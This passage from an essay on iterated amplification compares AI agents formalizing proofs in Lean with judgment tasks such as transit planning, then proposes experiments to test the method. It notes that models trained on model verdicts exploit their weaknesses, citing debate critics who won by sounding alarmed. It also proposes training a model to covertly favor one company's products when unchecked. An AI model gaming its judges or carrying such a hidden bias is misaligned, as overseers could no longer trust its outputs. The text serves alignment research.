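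The agents did not have to find the main line of either proof, though. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, explains that the September proof follows an exposition published in 1995. The November team received 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that Anthropic had already proved. Axiom's agents also started from a blueprint, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, whose project drew on 715 papers and books. Mathematicians had done the most difficult splitting over several decades, and the agents' achievement was to divide the milestones into much smaller pieces.

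### Work that no program can check

Lean removes most of the difficulties that Ought ran into. A formal statement contains everything that matters about a piece of the problem, so a helper can't misread it for lack of context. Lean rejects bad proofs, so the lead agent doesn't have to trust or even understand the helper. Agents can also try as often as they like without anybody judging the attempts.

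Mistakes therefore don't build up. A team led from Tsinghua University is formalizing parts of the same classification with a system called FormaTheoria. One of its proofs has a chain of 458 results that each depend on the one before (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). If a human or AI judge had approved each link with 99 percent reliability, the chance that the whole chain was sound would be about 1 percent.

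Even in mathematics, Lean can't check whether a formal statement has its intended meaning. The Tsinghua team considered faithfulness to the source text one of its main difficulties, and its system stops and refers uncertain cases to a person. Axiom found 34 places where it had to depart noticeably from the published record. Experts can manage this work because they only need to examine the definitions and main statements, and can leave the millions of lines of proof to the computer.

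Almost all the work on a transit plan is the kind that Lean leaves to people. Whether a new line is worth its cost depends on who would use it, what else the city could buy and how much weight to give the people whose homes are in the way. A subquestion about one of these can't include all the relevant context. If a model's verdict replaces the checker, errors start adding up again, and a model trained on those verdicts will learn to exploit their weaknesses. This has already happened in the debate experiments, where critics won by sounding alarmed.

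The proof teams are strong evidence that models can divide an enormous job and keep track of the pieces, but weak evidence that they can break a judgment into parts, which is the ability amplification needs.

No prominent project in 2025 or 2026 seems to have revived iterated amplification by name. The closest successor may be work in which models help to align other models. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude looked for ways for weak models to teach stronger ones, and later trained models to behave better on tests for problems such as deception. Anthropic found that Claude's best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. Christiano hoped that each generation would help to align the next in roughly this way. But Claude was trying to improve a benchmark score, and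 amplification was meant for cases where nobody has such a score.

### Three disagreements that experiments could narrow

The evidence justifies new experiments, but not a return to the whole plan. Supporters and sceptics disagree mainly about whether the method can be competitive, whether judgment can be split up, and whether anyone could trust the resulting model. Existing models are capable enough to test all three.

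Researchers could test competitiveness by reusing the design of Google DeepMind's debate experiment on competition mathematics. They could keep the weak judge and replace the debating opponent with a tree of copies of the judge, each checking part of the solution. Copies of the trained model would then make up the tree in the next round. All the methods would get the same total computation. If amplification raised accuracy less than debate did, or stopped improving after the first round, developers would have little reason to choose it.

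To find out whether judgment can be split up, researchers could repeat Ought's film-review experiment with models, using new texts because Roger Ebert's reviews are probably in the training data. One copy of the model would judge each claim after reading the whole text. In other versions, each copy would see only a small part of the text, and the researchers would vary the size of the parts and the time allowed. If accuracy rose to the full reader's level as the parts grew, while each part was still far smaller than the whole, the problem was that Ought's tasks were too small. If accuracy stayed well below that level, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

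Reliably distinguishing 69 percent accuracy from 65 percent would take a sample of about 2,200 claims per method, far more than Ought's 50 or so. With about four steps per argument and seven or eight judgments per step, as in Ought's deepest trees, each method would need more than 60,000 judgments, which is impractical with people but easy with models.

Trust in the distilled model is the hardest to test, because a real flaw might be one that nobody thought to look for. Researchers could start with a known flaw. They could train a model to favor a certain company's products whenever its overseer can't check the facts, then have a team that doesn't know about the bias run several rounds of amplification and distillation. A second series would use students with unrelated starting weights, to measure how much of the bias passes through the hidden route found in the work on subliminal learning.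 If the bias faded in both series, that would be the first direct evidence that amplification can repair a model's aims as well as its skills. If it survived only where the students shared the teacher's starting weights, developers could avoid the problem by changing base models between rounds, at considerable expense. If it survived in both, the induction would have failed on a flaw much simpler than the ones it was designed to keep out.
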